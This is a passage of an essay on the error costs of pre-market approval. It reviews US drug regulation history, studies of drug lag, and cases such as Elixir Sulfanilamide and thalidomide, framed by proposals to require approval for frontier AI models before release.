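# Error costs of pre-market approval: the drug lag evidence and frontier AI

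## Approval power and its two kinds of error

In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the test results and approved it. Regulators in many other countries have the same power. A regulator with this power can make two kinds of error. It can approve a product that does more harm than good, or it can reject, delay or discourage one that would have done more good than harm. Economists, doctors and political scientists have argued since the 1960s over how often the FDA makes each error and how much harm each one does. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence, because some researchers, officials and company heads want the most capable AI models to pass a similar check before release.

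### Testing joined to a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes approval regulation as having two parts. The regulator makes a firm test its product before some further step, such as selling it, and then uses the data to decide whether the firm may proceed. Approval power is the legal authority to do both. The two parts support each other. The FDA can write detailed rules for how firms run trials because firms need particular results from those trials to win approval. Firms also test more than they otherwise would, since the agency usually wants more proof than they would. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the system's cost therefore comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

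Several other kinds of regulation resemble pre-market approval. A disclosure duty makes a firm reveal what it found but gives nobody the right to stop the sale. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but they could release the models whatever the results were. Licensing a firm determines who may be in business, but a licensed restaurant can add a dish to its menu without asking anyone. Liability works through the courts after someone has been harmed. A country can have all of these at once, as the United States more or less does for drugs. The FDA also inspects factories, collects reports of side effects and can take an approved drug off the market. Lawyers call controls before sale *ex ante* and later ones *ex post*.

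The usual argument for checking drugs before they are sold is that patients and doctors lack reliable information about them. Seidman made this argument in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) by describing an unregulated drug market. Patients cannot judge a drug, so doctors choose for them, though doctors neither pay for it nor take it. A single doctor learns little from experience without a large controlled experiment. The main source of information is therefore the manufacturer, which has little reason to give a complete account because nobody can check its claims quickly. Seidman thought lawsuits against makers of prescription drugs were too difficult to correct this. His evidence was that manufacturers generally made larger claims and disclosed fewer hazards in the loosely regulated markets of Latin America than in the United States.

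### The laws of 1906, 1938 and 1962

American law established approval power in three steps. The first, the Federal Food and Drugs Act (1906), made adulterated and misbranded drugs illegal and punished offenders with a fine of up to $500 or a year in prison. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006), a history published by the FDA, explains that firms filed no information before marketing and that the government had to prove a label false. In a case about a worthless cancer treatment, the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover false claims that a medicine worked. Congress amended the law in 1912, but prosecutors then had to show that the seller meant to defraud. The promoter of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold for diabetes, won his case even though the government showed the jury death certificates of diabetics who had taken it.

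The second step came after a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous relative of antifreeze, and 107 people died. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (1938) required a firm to file an application with full reports of its safety investigations before selling a new drug across state lines. The government could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate, showed the drug to be unsafe, or failed to show that it was safe, so the burden of proof was now on the firm. But the application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day after filing, allowing the firm to sell the drug, unless officials refused the application or postponed the date, to no later than 180 days after filing.

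Seidman describes two further gaps in the 1938 system. The FDA could not demand evidence that a drug worked, though it did weigh effectiveness for lifesaving drugs, because the dictionary meaning of "safe" would have forced it to remove insulin. The law also exempted drugs that qualified investigators were still testing, so a doctor could give patients an unapproved drug as informal research, with almost no supervision and no duty to tell them.

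Congress closed these gaps in the third step, after news spread that an FDA medical officer had kept thalidomide, a sleeping pill linked to thousands of malformed babies in Western Europe, off the American market. The *Drug Amendments of 1962* kept a drug off the market until the agency approved it, whereas the agency's silence had previously counted as consent. The agency had 180 days either to approve an application or to offer the firm a hearing. The firm now also had to supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the statute defines as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The agency could require animal tests before any human trial, and researchers had to obtain their subjects' consent unless they judged this not feasible or against the patient's interests. A drug could later lose its approval because of new evidence, and could lose it immediately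 if it posed an imminent hazard.

The standard for substantial evidence has never been quite fixed. For decades the FDA normally expected two well-controlled trials, although it has had authority since 1997 to accept one trial with supporting evidence (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). In June 2026 the agency issued draft guidance that makes the single trial the starting point. A summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), lists what may replace the second trial, such as results in a related disease or evidence from similar drugs.

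The common statistical standard for a trial is a one-sided significance level of 0.025, so a drug with no effect would pass one trial by luck about one time in forty, and two independent trials about one time in 1,600. These figures are only an illustration, because they leave out the supporting evidence, the size of the effect and everything else a reviewer considers. But they show how officials can raise or lower the approval threshold, the strength of evidence a regulator requires to approve a drug, without any change in the statute. Under the draft, a weaker result may be enough if there was already good reason to expect the drug to work, and the usual 0.025 may be too lenient if there was little reason to expect it.

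### From laboratory to approval

A drug developer begins with laboratory and animal studies. Before testing the drug on people, it files an investigational new drug application. The FDA has 30 days to review the application and can put the trial on hold. Human trials then run through three phases, which the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, describes as follows.

| Phase | Participants | Length | What researchers look for | Share of drugs moving on |
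|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Tolerable dose, acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Signs of efficacy, more on side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Benefit in a specific population, rarer side effects | About 25–30% |

Multiplying the shares of drugs that pass each phase suggests that roughly six or seven of every hundred that enter Phase 1 get past Phase 3. This is weak evidence of mistakes in either direction, since it is correct to drop a drug that does nothing for patients.

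The developer then sends the FDA a new drug application with all its data, from animal studies to Phase 3 trials. According to FDA's *Step 4*, the companion guide, reviewers take 6 to 10 months over a complete application, while inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data. The agency may approve the drug or ask for further analysis or studies. If it asks for studies, the developer has to decide whether to go on. The ranges for the three phases and the review add up to about two to seven and a half years, most of it spent on trials.

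Even a large Phase 3 trial can miss rare side effects. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it in the trial. There is about a 74% chance that none of them will suffer liver failure. This is why the FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval, including through further studies that it calls Phase 4.

### The two errors

A drug can be worth having or not, and the regulator can let it through or not, which makes four outcomes. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, on the website FDAReview, sets them out in a table for drugs. A version for any product looks like this:

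| | Product does more good than harm | Product does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator approves** | Correct approval | False approval |
| **Regulator rejects, delays or discourages** | False refusal | Correct refusal |

The regulator knows which row it is in, but at the time it never knows which column. Trial results provide evidence about the column, but they are sometimes misleading.

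The table's columns also oversimplify. Aspirin causes stomach bleeding in normal use, yet almost everyone would still put it in the left column. Other drugs help some patients and injure others, which creates a difficulty that the table doesn't show. Seidman points out that the FDA's choice is nearly all or nothing, because it either keeps a drug off the market or allows it with almost no control over how doctors use it. A refusal that is right for patients as a group can therefore be wrong for a patient whose doctor could have told that the drug would help.

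False refusal takes three forms. In the simplest, the agency rejects a drug it should have approved. An essay from the Hoover Institution also includes the wrongful withdrawal of a useful drug, which is in effect a late rejection.

Delay is harder to judge. While a good drug is in trials, most of the people it would help go without it. Seidman quotes a spokesman for the American Medical Association who thought this might lead to more deaths than precise knowledge of the side effects would prevent. If a hypothetical drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, two extra years of testing would mean 2,000 deaths that it could have prevented. But nobody knows at the start whether a drug is good, and the same two years of testing would protect people from a bad one. Any system that tests before it approves will cause some loss from delay. People can reasonably disagree about how large that loss is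 and whether the testing prevents enough harm to justify it.

The third form, discouragement, happens before the regulator has anything to decide. Higher testing costs make some drugs not worth developing. Seidman's example is a drug for a rare disease, whose few buyers may never repay the expense. He also reports how submissions grew at one company, Parke-Davis. An epinephrine product took 27 pages in 1938, a new drug took 430 in 1958, a contraceptive took 12,370 in 1962, and the anaesthetic ketamine took more than 72,000, in 167 volumes, in 1968. The 1962 law can hardly explain all of this growth, because Congress passed it in October and the contraceptive submission dates from the same year. The products also differ, and a contraceptive for healthy women might deserve a longer submission than a cough remedy. Still, a firm facing 167 volumes will choose more carefully which drugs to start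 on. The drugs it never starts on leave no application behind, so this form of the error is the hardest to count.

Writers often call the two errors "type I" and "type II" but disagree on which is which. In statistics, a type I error means rejecting a starting assumption that is true. Drug trials start from the assumption that the drug does not work, so approving a useless drug is type I, and both FDAReview and the Hoover Institution number the errors that way. Someone who starts from the assumption that a product is harmless gets the reverse. Kaivanto's paper on AI governance, *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), uses "type I" for the mistaken refusal and "type II" for the mistaken approval. The numbering also varies among writers on drugs, since Townhall's column *FDA Policies Kill* (2018) numbers the errors as Kaivanto does.

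Confusing the two numberings can reverse the advice. Kaivanto concludes that a regulator should stop an innovation when the expected cost of type I errors is small enough compared with that of type II. A reader using the drug literature's numbering would take this to mean that regulators should block products when the expected cost of approving a bad one is small compared with that of refusing a good one. The terms "false approval" and "false refusal" are clumsier but avoid this misreading.

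### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Carpenter and Ezell describe these systems as having a wide range of uses, being expensive to develop, being open to misuse and posing risks to society as a whole. The last two traits are the main reason some people want approval before release. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) argued that such models could help people commit cybercrime or create biological dangers, and that a fault in one model could spread to the many products built on it. It judged the risks potentially as severe as those of the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, and recommended an approval gate at which developers would have to prove their case. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) collects statements from both sides of the debate. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, proposed to the US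 Senate an agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability, along with specific tests for a model to pass before deployment. Such licensing would be a form of approval power, because the tests could block a release. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (May 2026) quoted Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, as wanting new models released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two critics in AI Now's collection, call pre-market approval and its accompanying proposals a recipe for technological stagnation. They are applying to software the complaint about false refusal made against drug regulation.

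## Drugs delayed and drugs never developed

Economists began to measure false refusal about ten years after Congress passed the 1962 drug law, when the flow of new medicines had clearly shrunk. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), counted new chemical entities, or drugs whose active compound nobody had marketed before. Firms introduced 233 of them in the United States from 1957 to 1961, but only 76 from 1967 to 1971. The missing drugs may have been the useless ones that Congress wanted to stop, but the fall could also mean that patients were going without good drugs.

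### Peltzman's estimate

The Chicago school economist Sam Peltzman tried to tell these possibilities apart in a 1973 study. He first estimated how many drugs were missing. He assumed that firms develop new drugs in response to growing demand, which he measured using indicators such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He fitted this relationship to data from 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict how many drugs would have appeared afterwards under the old law. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, reports the result as a fall from 41 new chemical entities a year to 16. American introductions also fell by 54% relative to British ones.

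Peltzman then used demand curves, which show how much of a product people would buy at each price, to estimate what the missing drugs were worth. A buyer who would have paid $8 for something that costs $5 gains $3. Economists call the sum of these gains over all buyers the consumer surplus.

Seidman explains how Peltzman used the curves to look for waste. Supporters of the 1962 law believed that exaggerated claims had led doctors to prescribe too much of drugs that did not work. If so, demand for a new drug should have dropped as doctors learned the truth. Suppose doctors prescribe a new $5 drug 1,000 times in its first year, but only 800 times a year once they know how well it works. The 200 extra prescriptions were mistakes. If their value to patients ranged from $3 to $5 and averaged $4, patients paid about $1 too much for each and wasted about $200 in total. Peltzman compared demand for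 real drugs soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference. He concluded that there had been little waste before 1962 for the law to prevent.

He also found that early demand for new drugs was lower after 1962 than before. He attributed this to the law's limits on what firms could claim, which he thought left doctors with less information. His estimates for consumers as a whole were as follows.

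| Effect of the 1962 law | Estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Less spending on ineffective drugs | Gain of about $100 million |
| Fewer new drugs and less information | Loss of $300–400 million |
| Weaker competition, so higher prices | Loss of about $50 million |

The net loss was therefore $250–350 million a year, which Peltzman compared to a tax of 5 to 10% on drug purchases.

These figures leave out deaths and injuries. Peltzman dealt with those separately and more tentatively, weighing an occasional disaster like thalidomide against delays to major advances. Gieringer's *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985) reports Peltzman's rough figures as $200 million a year lost through delay and less than $50 million gained from injuries avoided. But according to Seidman, Peltzman thought the safest conclusion was that the law had so far neither prevented much harm nor held back any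 extraordinary advance.

In one check that did not depend on sales, Peltzman looked at how hospitals, state assistance panels and the American Medical Association rated new drugs. The raters judged fewer than 10% ineffective both before and after 1962. Mulligan adds that drugs the Association called ineffective were more common before the law but took a slightly larger share of sales after it.

### The Nelson hearings

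Milton Friedman publicised Peltzman's findings in *Newsweek*, and Senator Gaylord Nelson's subcommittee held five days of hearings in February and March 1973. Seidman, who interviewed some of those involved, writes that the staff saw the hearings as a chance to refute the critics.

FDA officials denied that the law had reduced innovation and pointed out that the decline began before 1962. Peltzman knew this, and had tested for and found a change in the link between demand and new drugs after the law. The officials did not respond to that finding. But Grabowski and colleagues later identified a weakness in his method. He attributed the whole gap between the predicted and actual number of new drugs to the law, so his estimate also included the effect of anything else that made drugs harder to develop after 1962.

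The officials also said that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, which would mean that only minor ones had disappeared. Peltzman later replied that their criteria were highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a statistically significant change. Sales figures from Grabowski and colleagues also count against the FDA's claim. If only minor drugs had disappeared, the average new drug's share of sales should have risen. The combined share fell from 20% for the new drugs of 1957–61 to 5.5% for those of 1967–71, and the average share per drug fell from about 0.09% to 0.07%. Sales are a poor measure of the importance of drugs for rare diseases, but there is no sign that firms had shifted towards those.

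The hearings also raised the question of whether sales measure medical value. Nelson cited a drug that doctors prescribed often, although most experts thought they should hardly ever use it. Peltzman answered that he did not take demand as proof of scientific merit, but that if a drug is a real advance, "somebody ought to be buying it."

That reply is reasonable for good drugs, but it doesn't settle the matter for bad ones. Peltzman's test for waste works only if doctors discover within four years that a drug is useless. Without controlled trials, many might never discover it, and a great deal of waste could go undetected because sales stayed steady. The largest loss in his table is open to a similar doubt, since lower demand after 1962 might mean that doctors had less information, as he thought, or that they were hearing fewer false claims. Gieringer, who shared Peltzman's low opinion of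 the law, also objected to using industry revenue as a measure of health, because worthless patent medicines had often sold extremely well.

Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that British patients had and Americans lacked. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, but said that he was no pharmacologist and that his result depended just as much on drugs nobody had developed. The FDA said it could not put a dollar value on a human life, but it told the subcommittee that the benefits of regulation far outweighed the risks, without measuring either. An economist on a later government review panel said the evidence allowed no firm judgment of the law's overall effect on consumers, and Seidman thought this was perhaps right.

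### Separating regulation from other causes

Several things besides the law could have reduced the number of new drugs. Researchers might have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s. Firms might have adopted better but expensive tests for birth defects and poisoning even without the law, to protect themselves from lawsuits. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Nelson's subcommittee that this fear alone would have cut the number of adventurous drugs, even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

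Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate these causes by using Britain as a control. British firms worked with the same science and faced the same fear after thalidomide, which had injured many children there. But Britain did not begin reviewing drugs for safety before sale until 1963, and did not require formal proof that they worked until 1971. The researchers compared how many new chemical entities each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of research spending, in constant 1963 dollars.

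| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened without the 1962 law, the law accounts for the remaining factor of two. Regressions gave similar answers. One applied the British rate of decline, about 15% a year, to the American data, and the remaining drop implied that regulation had multiplied the cost of each new drug by 2.3. Another measured the strictness of regulation by the FDA's average approval time, which rose from 7 months before 1962 to 27 months from 1967, and gave a factor of about 1.8. On that estimate, regulation was responsible for more than a third of the total rise in cost per drug, whereas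 Peltzman had blamed it for the entire loss of new drugs.

The authors tried to err on the low side by treating the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation. But Britain had also become stricter in 1963, and British firms wanted to sell in America, where the new law raised their costs. British productivity also fell faster than American productivity after 1970, about when Britain's own efficacy rule came into force, as one would expect if such rules are costly.

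Still, the comparison includes only two years of British data from before the American law. American productivity was already falling by about 10% a year in the late 1950s. The method also attributes to regulation the effects of anything else that changed only in America after 1962.

Other estimates vary widely. An earlier model by the economist Martin Baily implied that regulation had more than tripled the cost of a new drug, after allowing for the exhaustion of easy discoveries. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the effect of exhaustion nearly disappeared, so the model was not a stable way to separate that effect from regulation's. Gieringer cites an estimate by Steven Wiggins, based only on data from the 1970s, that regulation had reduced the number of new drugs by 60%.

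A rough doubling of the cost per drug seems the best supported of these figures, but it doesn't count the benefits of the extra spending. Part of that money paid for controlled trials, whose results help doctors better judge when to use a drug.

### Drugs that Britain had first

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, supplied the list of drugs that Nelson had demanded. He and Louis Lasagna compared the new drugs that reached Britain and the United States from 1962 to the end of 1971, assuming that the two countries' regulation had been much more alike before 1962. They reported in *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975) that nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. For drugs available in both countries, they added up the years by which each country was ahead, and Britain's total was double America's.

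The gap was widest for heart, lung and stomach drugs and for diuretics, and there was no clear difference for cancer drugs. Cromolyn sodium, which helps prevent asthma attacks, reached American patients five and a half years after British patients. The United States was the 56th country to get it and the 51st to get rifampin, one of the least toxic of the highly effective tuberculosis drugs.

Wardell and Lasagna reviewed the medical evidence on most of the drugs and surveyed specialists, because a count of drugs does not show whether they were worth having. British doctors who used carbenoxolone for stomach ulcers estimated that it spared a fifth of their patients surgery. The average American doctor in a Rochester survey had heard of fewer than two of the twelve drugs on the list, which means few American doctors could have complained that the drugs were missing.

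British doctors could prescribe nitrazepam, a sleeping pill much safer in overdose than barbiturates, about five years before the FDA approved any drug of its class for sleep. In that time, accidental poisoning with sedatives and sleeping pills killed at least 3,700 Americans. In New Zealand, where officials encouraged doctors to switch, nitrazepam made up a third of sleeping-pill use by 1971. Wardell and Lasagna inferred that a third of the American deaths from sleeping pills were preventable, or up to about 1,200. Their estimate assumes that American officials would have promoted the switch as New Zealand's did. It also doesn't account for Valium and Librium, two drugs of the same class that were already on sale and could have been partial substitutes. Doctors could legally have prescribed them for sleep, though official policy discouraged it.

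Wardell and Lasagna also looked for harm that the United States had escaped. Britain had sold several drugs that manufacturers later withdrew or restricted, including the arthritis drug ibufenac, which injured some patients' livers. They judged that such drugs had added very little to the total harm from medicines. They did not count the asthma deaths of the 1960s that many doctors blamed on inhalers, because the epidemic did not come from a new drug. They concluded that the United States had lost more than it had gained by its caution. This is a judgment by two informed critics rather than a measurement, since no system recorded drugs' benefits the way doctors reported their side effects.

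The FDA took this work more seriously than Peltzman's. In 1973 one of its officials had told Nelson that American patients were not missing any significant drug known to be safe and effective. Seidman points out that this was nearly a tautology, because the FDA would not regard a drug as known to be safe and effective until the evidence met its own standard. In 1974 Richard Crout, who ran the agency's drug bureau, withdrew the claim. He told another Senate hearing that some foreign drugs offered gains in safety, effectiveness or convenience, and that the standards in the law made a lag inevitable.

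But the law may not have been the only cause. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official had been able to block heart drugs, and the agency approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972. It then changed the management, and approvals resumed under the same statute. Wardell thought the requirement to prove efficacy was reasonable and blamed the way officials interpreted it. In *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979), he reported that the lag had nevertheless continued. Up to March 1979, three to four times as many drugs had become available only in Britain as only in the United States. He dismissed as preposterous the FDA's suggestion that scientists had run short of leads, but the threefold fall in British productivity still needs explaining.

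### The beta-blockers

Both sides used practolol, a beta-blocker, as an example. Beta-blockers slow the heart by blocking the effects of adrenaline. The FDA approved the first one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain. It did not approve the drug for angina until 1973, and had still not approved it for high blood pressure by 1975. Practolol affected the lungs less, so British doctors could give it to some patients with asthma who could not tolerate propranolol. In the United States, large trials stopped for a time because of a suspicion that the newer beta-blockers caused tumours in one strain of mouse. Wardell and Lasagna replied that doctors already used many drugs that cause tumours in animals.

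Practolol then proved dangerous for a different reason, damaging the eyes, skin and abdominal lining of some patients. Gieringer's list of drug disasters includes about 1,000 claims for injury from practolol in Britain between 1969 and 1975, about 100 of them severe. This gave defenders of the lag an example of harm that Americans had avoided.

Wardell still used practolol as an example in 1979, when he knew about the injuries. He estimated that it would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally in patients who had had heart attacks. The United States had about four times as many people as Britain, so at British rates of injury it would have had some 4,000 claims over six years, about 400 of them severe. On these numbers, practolol would have been well worth having.

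However, another beta-blocker, timolol, could provide the same benefit as practolol. The FDA approved it to prevent second heart attacks in November 1981, seven months after the publication of a trial which implied that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. Gieringer estimated that this seven-month delay led to 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. He also noted some evidence for this use of beta-blockers as early as 1974, and estimated that the seven-year wait led to 45,000 to 70,000 deaths.

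The larger figure is much less secure. It depends on the assumptions that regulators should have acted on the evidence of 1974 and that doctors would have given the drug to every suitable patient at once. But a regulator that accepts evidence of that strength will also accept it for drugs that later fail. Gieringer also concedes that propranolol was on sale in the United States throughout, so doctors could have prescribed it after heart attacks without waiting for the FDA. But doctors were generally reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, and the manufacturer could not promote propranolol for this one. The main things American patients lacked were proof that a beta-blocker would prevent a second heart attack and a label that included this use. Part of the delay was therefore the time it took to run a convincing trial.

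Gieringer made a similar calculation for drugs in general. He used death statistics and the opinions of medical experts to estimate that new drugs reduced annual deaths by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977. In a population of about 200 million, the lower figure means 100,000 fewer deaths a year by 1977. If every drug had arrived a year later, the whole improvement would have come a year later too, and there would have been about 100,000 more deaths over the 27 years, or 37,000 a decade. The higher figure gives 76,000 a decade.

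He acknowledged that this may be too high. Drugs for high blood pressure produced much of the improvement, yet most patients went without effective treatment for years after the first ones came on the market. Surveys in the early 1960s found that only 12% of people with high blood pressure had it under control, and the share reached 45% or more only after a national education campaign in the 1970s. A year's delay at the FDA might not have changed the date of that campaign. Also, drugs approved before 1962, when reviews were short, saved most of the lives, so the calculation measures the value of good drugs more than the effect of the law.

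### A half-year delay of COVID-19 vaccines

A drug that nobody developed is hard to value because nobody knows which disease it would have treated. Mulligan, an economist at the University of Chicago, pointed out that a pandemic vaccine avoids this problem. He estimated what a delay of the COVID-19 vaccines cost the United States, assuming the delay was six months. Moderna had made its first batch for trials by 7 February 2020, and the FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

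Mulligan's simpler method counts only deaths. He took 500,000 American deaths a year, a vaccine that prevents 90% of them, and a value of $2.1 million for each life:

0.5 years × 500,000 deaths × 0.9 × $2.1 million ≈ $0.47 trillion.

The value per life is low by American standards. He started from nearly $10 million and reduced it because the people who died of COVID-19 were mostly old or ill and had about four years of healthy life left on average.

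His fuller method includes what people gave up to avoid infection. Let E be people's exposure to the disease, U(E) the benefit they get from the work, schooling and socializing that expose them, and t the harm to health from each unit of exposure. Their net benefit is U(E) − tE. A vaccine lowers t, and people then go out more, so U(E) rises. A count of deaths doesn't include this second gain. Mulligan had earlier estimated that a complete shutdown of non-essential activity would cost $4.3 trillion over six months and cut private production by 25.4%. A vaccine that raises production by 3% recovers 3/25.4 of that cost, or $0.51 trillion, and one that raises it by 10% recovers $1.7 trillion. Adding $0.17 to 0.35 trillion for deaths prevented gives a total of about $0.7 to 2 trillion.

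Most of that range comes from the effect on production, which Mulligan assumed rather than measured. The calculation also relies on hindsight, because the large trials that showed the vaccines worked took up much of the time he counts as lost. A regulator that authorised vaccines in June 2020 would have had to accept any candidate with equally early results, including ones that might have failed. The estimate is more useful as a measure of what it costs to delay a vaccine that works. Dividing it by six gives roughly $110 to 340 billion a month, so even a few weeks of unnecessary paperwork would be very expensive.

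Mulligan also argues that people who cannot get a product turn to substitutes that may be untested. While Americans waited for vaccines, school districts closed classrooms and a fifth of adults skipped or postponed appointments for serious health problems. No agency required proof that these measures were safe or effective. Mulligan cites research that found full in-person teaching prevented most of the loss in maths scores that came with remote or hybrid teaching. In an older example, from 2010, the FDA had the opioid OxyContin replaced with a version that was harder to crush and misuse. Several studies concluded that many users moved to heroin and later to illegal fentanyl, which killed far more people than the change could have saved.

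The argument applies better to some of these cases than to others. Most states closed their schools on 16 March 2020, the day Moderna first gave its vaccine to a volunteer, so no approval system could have prevented the closures. Faster approval might have shortened them, since many districts waited for teachers to be vaccinated before reopening. But the argument is right that a regulator that keeps out a harmful product does less good than it appears to if people turn to something worse.

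### The lag today

The United States no longer lags behind Europe in approving new drugs. Research reviewed in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (2025) found that between 2001 and 2010 the FDA was already authorising new drugs about three months earlier on average than the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Congress introduced fees and review deadlines in 1992, which probably helped, though critics have asked whether they made approvals less safe.

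In *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays*, Papanicolas, Wouters and colleagues (2026) took the 241 new drugs that the FDA or the EMA approved between 2014 and 2018 and recorded when firms submitted them to five regulators, up to the end of 2022.

| Regulator | Share of the drugs submitted or approved by end of 2022 | Median review time | Average delay in applying, compared with the FDA |
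|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 98% | 9.6 months | – |
| European Union | 85% | 14.1 months | 1.5 months |
| Canada | 71% | Between 9.2 and 14.1 months | About 6 months |
| Australia | 63% | Between 9.2 and 14.1 months | About 16 months |
| Japan | 49% | 9.2 months | About 10 months |

Firms applied to the FDA first for 70% of the drugs. Brown University School of Public Health (2026) presented the study as a challenge to the drug industry's claim that Americans get medicines sooner because their regulator is faster. The challenge holds for Canada, Australia and Japan, where the wait before firms applied was much longer than any difference in review times. But in Europe, slower review added 4.5 months and later applications added only 1.5.

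Other data point to slower European reviews. *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* reports a median review time of 200 days at the FDA and 426 in Europe for cancer drugs from 2010 to 2019, although firms typically applied to the two agencies within weeks of each other. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* gives review times of 244 days at the FDA and 353 at the EMA for rare-disease drugs that the FDA approved between mid-2020 and mid-2023. The EMA figure excludes the final step of authorisation.

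Americans also have more new drugs to choose from. AJMC (2026) reports 519 new drugs in the United States between 2014 and 2024, compared with 412 each in France and Germany and 395 in Switzerland. Some of the extra drugs add little. Papanicolas and colleagues used ratings by Canadian, French and German authorities to sort drugs by how much they improved on existing treatment. Firms submitted 98% of the more valuable drugs to the EMA, but only 81% of the others.

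Officials and doctors in Japan now worry about drug loss (drugs that never arrive) as well as drug lag (drugs that arrive late). By the end of 2022, firms had not submitted about half of the 241 drugs to the Japanese regulator, including 27% of the more valuable ones. Yet Japan's reviews were the fastest of the five. A country can have fast reviews and still lose many drugs, because firms decide whether to apply before any review begins. Firms tended to apply earlier where the market was larger, but the study can't separate the effect of prices and market size on Japan's loss from the effect of what firms must do to prepare an application.

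Critics of the FDA now focus less on how it compares with regulators in other countries and more on the total time that approval takes. *FDA delays cost Americans trillions and slow lifesaving drugs, new report says* (Macias, 2026) quotes Tomas Philipson, an economist and former White House adviser, who puts that time at about a decade, most of it spent on trials of effectiveness rather than safety. All five regulators require such trials, so comparisons between countries cannot measure how much the trials harm patients everywhere.

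## Harmful drugs stopped and harmful drugs approved

The trials and reviews that delay good drugs also keep bad ones away from patients. American drug law grew out of two disasters. A simple test would have prevented one of them, but the drug that caused the other might have passed most tests of its day.

### Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

Sulfanilamide tablets were already a useful treatment for infections in 1937, when the makers of Elixir Sulfanilamide dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison, to produce a liquid version. The company checked the taste, look and smell but not the safety, and no law required a safety test. After the first deaths, FDA inspectors tracked down nearly all of the 240 gallons the company had made. The six or so gallons they could not recover account for the 107 deaths, so at the same rate the whole batch would have killed more than 4,000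 people. The inspectors could seize the product only because its label was false, since "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it did not. Few cases make a better argument for the 1938 law, because a cheap test on a few laboratory animals, lasting a few weeks, would have revealed the danger and prevented nearly all the harm.

Thalidomide is a more difficult case. The German company Chemie Grünenthal promoted it as a sedative without side effects, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Its American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the FDA in September 1960, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Under the 1938 law, the company could have started selling the drug sixty days later if the FDA had not acted. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing the application, told the company it was incomplete. She was still asking for more data in late 1961, when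 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies with missing or shortened limbs. Merrell then withdrew the application. *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024) puts the number of deformed babies at more than 10,000, mainly in Europe and Australia.

Many Americans took thalidomide anyway, because the law exempted drugs under investigation. Seidman reports that 1,200 doctors received over 2.5 million tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, of whom 624 were reportedly pregnant. Ten women who took these tablets in the first three months of pregnancy had deformed babies. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* instead gives at least 207 pregnant patients and 17 affected babies, while Hooper and Henderson give 12 American victims. Some of the difference may come from pills that women obtained abroad, which Seidman's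 figure excludes. All the counts may be too low. *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US* describes research by the writer Jennifer Vanderbes, who found that several American firms distributed unmarked samples for more than five years. These reached tens of thousands of patients who did not know what they were taking, including hundreds of pregnant women.

A rough calculation suggests how much harm from thalidomide the FDA prevented. WETA puts the number of affected German babies at more than 2,500. The United States had a little over three times as many people as West Germany, so similar use over a similar period would have affected about 8,000 American babies. But Germans could buy the drug for about four years before its dangers became known, and Americans would have had it for only about one. Assuming an even rate of use, that reduces the figure to about 2,000.

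### Would the 1962 rules have stopped thalidomide?

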